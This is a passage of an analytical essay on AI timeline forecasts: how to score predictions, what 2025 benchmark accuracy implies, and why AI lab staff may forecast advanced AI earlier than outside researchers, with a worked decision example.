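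One solution is for outsiders to supply the missing definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI", and gives the prediction, so defined, about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but asks for more precision and earlier checkpoints. But if early 2027 passes without powerful AI in this sense, Anthropic could still say it meant something else.

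A forecast without a probability is equally hard to score. Suppose AI is not better than almost all humans at almost all things by the end of 2027. If Amodei had thought it 90% likely that it would be, his forecast would get a Brier score of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is very poor. If he had thought it 20% likely, the score would be 0.04, which is very good. His recorded words are consistent with either probability. Altman's prediction about agents also lacks a probability, yet the Ledger marks it "missed", as if "may" were a firm promise.

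If lab leaders attached probabilities to their forecasts, it would be harder for them to be wrong in public with little consequence, and harder for critics to call them wrong when they weren't.

### From next year to the 2040s

If someone's forecasts for 2025 were accurate, that is some reason to trust their forecasts for 2026 and a weaker reason to trust their forecasts for 2047. How much weaker depends on whether people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive also made different short-range forecasts.

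Suppose Ines expects HLMI in 2030 and Hugo expects it in 2060. If both forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% and both turn out to be right, the result gives no reason to prefer either. The general rule for weighing evidence is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if Ines is right) / (chance of the result if Hugo is right)

and here the fraction is 1, so the odds stay where they were. Now suppose that Ines's view gave AI a 25% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 and Hugo's gave it 5%. The fraction is then 5. A reader who had thought there was a 20% chance that Ines was right, which is odds of 1 to 4, should move to 5 to 4, or about 56%.

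The 2025 survey looks more like the first case. Being right about benchmarks in 2025 was compatible with both earlier and later timelines. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents had a median of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on benchmarks, which naively suggests that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later timelines were just as accurate, and even did very slightly better, though by no more than chance would produce.

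The group's own staff did well in that contest. Of those who agreed to share their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These results are a reason to take their short-range forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to believe their date for superhuman researchers, because others near the top may have had much later dates.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores show. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that benchmarks measure much of what HLMI requires. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike most real research. Todd adds that most forecasters,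 including those who underestimated progress on benchmarks, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

Counting correct forecasts also exaggerates the evidence. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. A forecaster who correctly guessed how much that ability would improve would do well on all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, so five good forecasts may be little more evidence than one.

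The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is more informative, because people with long timelines would give the predicted milestone almost no chance. Suppose the group's view implies a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and a typical long-timeline view implies 2%. If the milestone arrives by then, the odds favoring the group's view over the long-timeline view rise by a factor of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. If it doesn't, those odds fall by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5.

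## Working out what a gap of a given size implies

Most of the forecasts on which lab staff and other researchers disagree can't be checked for years, so anyone using them now has to ask why the two groups differ. Lab staff might see evidence earlier than others or get more out of AI at work. Labs might also attract people who already expected rapid progress, or give their staff a financial reason to expect it. These causes can produce gaps of different sizes. The calculations below start from a 20-year wait for HLMI, the median answer in 2023 among researchers asked when its probability would reach 50%.

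### Seeing new models first

Lab staff can use models before the public can. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so some of its staff had a lead of up to seven months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* also measures the advantage in months, but warns that a two-month lead can give staff far more information when progress is fast. Six months is a reasonable round figure for the lead.

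That limits how large a gap early access can explain. Suppose insiders and outsiders reason in the same way, and insiders simply see everything six months sooner. Outsiders will then believe in June what insiders believed in December, so

gap = lead × speed at which the outsiders' median year moves

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, published researchers' median year for HLMI moved earlier by about 11 years per year. At that rate, a six-month lead produces a gap of five or six years. At the 2016 to 2022 rate, one year over six years, the same lead produces a gap of one month. A six-month lead could sustain a 20-year gap only if outsiders moved their median 20 years earlier every six months, and at that rate the median would soon reach the present.

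The best reply is that a new model can change someone's estimate of the pace of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, estimates that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months. If someone estimates the wait for advanced AI by dividing the remaining progress by the pace, learning that the pace had doubled would cut a 20-year wait to 10. A few months of data can therefore move an insider's forecast a decade away from outsiders' forecasts, at least until outsiders see the same data. But one unusually good model may be a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace.

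The estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed public evidence on the subject. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. A 20-year wait would shrink to about 18 years at 1.1 times the old pace, 14 years at 1.4 and 7 years at 2.9.

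Those figures assume that the new pace stays constant. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Researchers disagreed about such feedback loops long before METR's report. In the 2023 ESPAI, 299 people judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. AI Impacts reports that 29% thought it likely to be right and 47% thought it unlikely. Two people with the same inside knowledge could therefore give dates many years apart because they disagree about feedback loops.

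The AI Futures Project provides something close to a natural experiment on how much inside information shifts forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before. In November, after METR published its report, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved one to two years earlier. Three months of mostly public evidence early in 2026 had moved his median for an automated coder by a similar amount. The milestones are different, and Lifland and colleagues had other reasons for the November change, but a look inside Anthropic seems to have shifted their forecasts about as much as one eventful quarter did. Someone who began with a median of 2050 might have moved further.

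Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many people were surprised, because lab staff had been saying for months that what they saw pointed to short timelines. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old pace. Something that would take 20 years at the old pace would arrive little more than a year sooner at 1.9 times that pace than at 1.7. Outsiders could have had most of the information earlier by believing what insiders told them.

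Some of the evidence may never be published, though, so a gap that depends on it could last for years. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

### Using AI every day

Sacher and colleagues attribute the staff's expectations to their experience with AI. Most of the staff say AI cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters, but such estimates can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

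METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, in a February update.

| Group in the second trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from joining. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI, and those people may be the most like lab staff.

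The first trial suggests a rough correction for self-reports. A task that felt as if it took 80% of the usual time actually took 119%, about one and a half times as long as it felt. If Anthropic's staff are wrong by the same factor, a task that seems to take a quarter of the usual time takes about 37%, which is still almost three times as fast as without AI. The saving would disappear only if they were much worse at judging their own speed than the programmers in the trial.

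Anthropic's internal surveys have had other problems. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey on model use was too small, and that its questions were poorly framed and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* raises similar doubts about the exact wording of a later survey's question and how long people spent on it.

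Cotra offers a way to check such reports against the pace of progress. AI progress comes from better software ideas and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the ideas, they must come perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding ideas takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

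The match is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed overall pace. At a pace of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a labor speedup of only about three, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The two figures also aren't fully independent, because METR's team read employee surveys as part of its work.

Even large differences in experience may shift a forecast by only a few years. In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast the automation of coding by taking the speedup from AI, subtracting one, and estimating how long the result takes to double. If a university researcher thinks AI makes people 1.5 times as fast, a lab employee thinks four times, and both use this method, their starting points are 0.5 and 3, about 2.6 doublings apart. The employee's date is then 1.3 years earlier if each doubling takes six months, or 2.6 years earlier if each takes a year. An employee who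 says twelve times would give a date two to five years earlier than the researcher's.

The method doesn't work for someone who thinks AI doesn't speed up work at all, because a speedup of zero stays zero however many times it doubles. With no trend to extrapolate, that person could reasonably give almost any date. A programmer who accepted METR's first result in 2025 and has barely used AI since may be in this position. Most published researchers probably aren't, since they can use the same public models as everyone else.

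### Hiring people who already expect it

Hiring alone could give a lab's staff much earlier timelines than the field, without anyone changing their mind. If a lab hired only from the quarter of researchers who expect advanced AI soonest, its median employee would be in the middle of that quarter, at the field's 12.5th percentile.

In the published ESPAI figures, the 15th percentile was seven years away in October 2023, so the 12.5th percentile was 2030 or earlier. The next table gives an estimate of the 12.5th percentile, based on a lognormal distribution of the wait fitted to the 15th percentile and the median. It also gives estimates for weaker kinds of selection, made the same way.

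| How the lab hires | Its median employee's place in the field | Wait for HLMI | Gap from the field's 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the earliest quarter | 12.5th percentile | About 6 years | About 14 years |
| Only from the earlier half | 25th percentile | About 10 years | About 10 years |
| From everyone, but people in the earlier half are twice as likely to join | 37.5th percentile | About 14 years | About 6 years |

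Hiring could therefore account for every gap between expert groups that answered the same question, since the largest was ten years. Judging by the other half of the ESPAI sample, which got the fixed-year question, hiring could even account for a raw gap of 20 years. The middle researcher in that half gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, and the most optimistic 15% gave it at least that chance within 10. If a lab hired only from the earliest quarter of that half, its middle researcher would put the 50% point at least 30 years sooner than the middle researcher in the whole half.

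People's timelines affect whether they choose to work at a lab, even though labs are unlikely to ask applicants about them. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to give up a professorship to build it. But some people with very short timelines refuse to work at a lab because they think its work is dangerous, which would narrow the gap. The third row of the table seems the most realistic to me, though there is no data on how strong this self-selection is.

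If lab staff expect advanced AI sooner only because of whom the labs hire, their earlier dates add no new evidence about AI, as with the Conjecture poll. Those dates could still be right, because people may have joined a lab after reading the evidence well. A good forecasting record would support that explanation better than their choice of employer does.

### Having a reason to say so

Besides the shares that staff own, labs need money for data centers, and investors are more willing to provide it if they expect powerful AI soon. Lab staff are probably still worth asking about timelines, but these incentives are likely to bias their answers toward earlier dates.

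A small number of insincere answers can lower the median forecast a lot. Suppose a lab's staff hold the same range of views as the field, but some give the company's early date whatever they really think. If one in ten does this, the median wait falls from 20 years to about 17, and if three in ten do, to about 11.

Some of the people who give the earliest dates have no obvious financial reason to do so. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, still gives some of the earliest dates of any well-known forecaster, and has joined Lifland and colleagues in calling for an industry-wide pause. Amodei has called for a slowdown even though it would hurt the company he runs, at least in the short run. These are good reasons to doubt that money fully explains the early forecasts.

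Public statements by former staff and chief executives are weaker evidence about staff in general. An employee who leaves because AGI looks far off has little reason to publish a warning, so the public hears mostly from former staff who expect AGI soon. A chief executive's claim that the product may soon be dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising.

A better test is to compare what a company says in public with what it says in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It said the true figure might plausibly be higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly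 two" would have told readers more.

If the public wording was misleading, it made progress look slower, which is the opposite of hype. Anthropic may also have had a reason to do that, since its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress. This is one case, and it concerns the current pace rather than a predicted date, but it shows that not all of a lab's incentives favor short timelines.

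### Telling the causes apart

A ten-year gap could come from hiring, incentives or a changed view of the trend, so we can't identify the cause from its size alone. Tracking how the gap changes would be more informative.

| Cause | What should happen to the gap |
|---|---|
| Early sight of new models | It closes within months as outsiders see the same evidence |
| Daily use | It grows with time at the lab, and shrinks when outsiders get the same tools |
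| Hiring | It is already there on an employee's first day |
| Incentives | It shrinks when answers are secret, and after people leave and sell their shares |

The AI Futures Project's move towards earlier dates after METR's report fits the first row. Nobody seems to have published the data needed to check the other three at a frontier lab. More than one cause probably contributes, and their effects can't simply be added up, since someone who joined a lab because they expected advanced AI soon will also use its models every day and own some of its shares.

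### Using two forecasts that disagree

Even a ten-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty in one typical forecast. If AGI arrives before 2100, the middle half of the LEAP experts' forecast, from the 25% year to the 75% year, runs from 2039 to 2065. For an insider whose whole forecast was ten years earlier, that range would be 2029 to 2055. The year 2045 falls within both ranges, so AGI arriving then would be unsurprising under either forecast.

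The same gap can matter a lot for a decision with a deadline. The insider gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the median expert gives it about 27% on the same condition, estimated from a straight line between LEAP's published points.

Here is a hypothetical example, with invented numbers throughout. Julia runs a government agency and is considering a program that would cost $1 billion. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the program will prevent $5 billion of damage, and otherwise it will achieve nothing. A lab employee tells her that the chance of AGI by then is 40%, and a university researcher says 10%. If she gives the employee's forecast a weight of w, the combined probability is

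p = w × 40% + (1 − w) × 10%

| Weight on the lab employee | Combined probability | Expected damage prevented | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $0.50 billion | No |
| 25% | 17.5% | $0.88 billion | No |
| 50% | 25% | $1.25 billion | Yes |
| 75% | 32.5% | $1.63 billion | Yes |
| 100% | 40% | $2.00 billion | Yes |

The program is worth its cost if the combined probability is above 20%, which requires Julia to give the employee's estimate more than a third of the weight. The disagreement wouldn't matter if the program prevented $20 billion of damage, because Julia should then pay for it even if she believed only the university researcher. It also wouldn't matter at $2 billion, since she should then turn the program down even if she believed only the employee.

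The causes of the gap can help Julia decide how much weight to give the employee's forecast. If the employee's 40% depends on unreleased models that the researcher hasn't seen, it deserves more weight. If the employee would have said 40% before joining the lab, the job adds little to the forecast's credibility. She should also ask whether the researcher has already moved from, say, 5% to 10% after hearing what lab staff expect, because a simple average would then count some of the staff's evidence twice. She only needs to decide whether the employee deserves more than a third of the weight.
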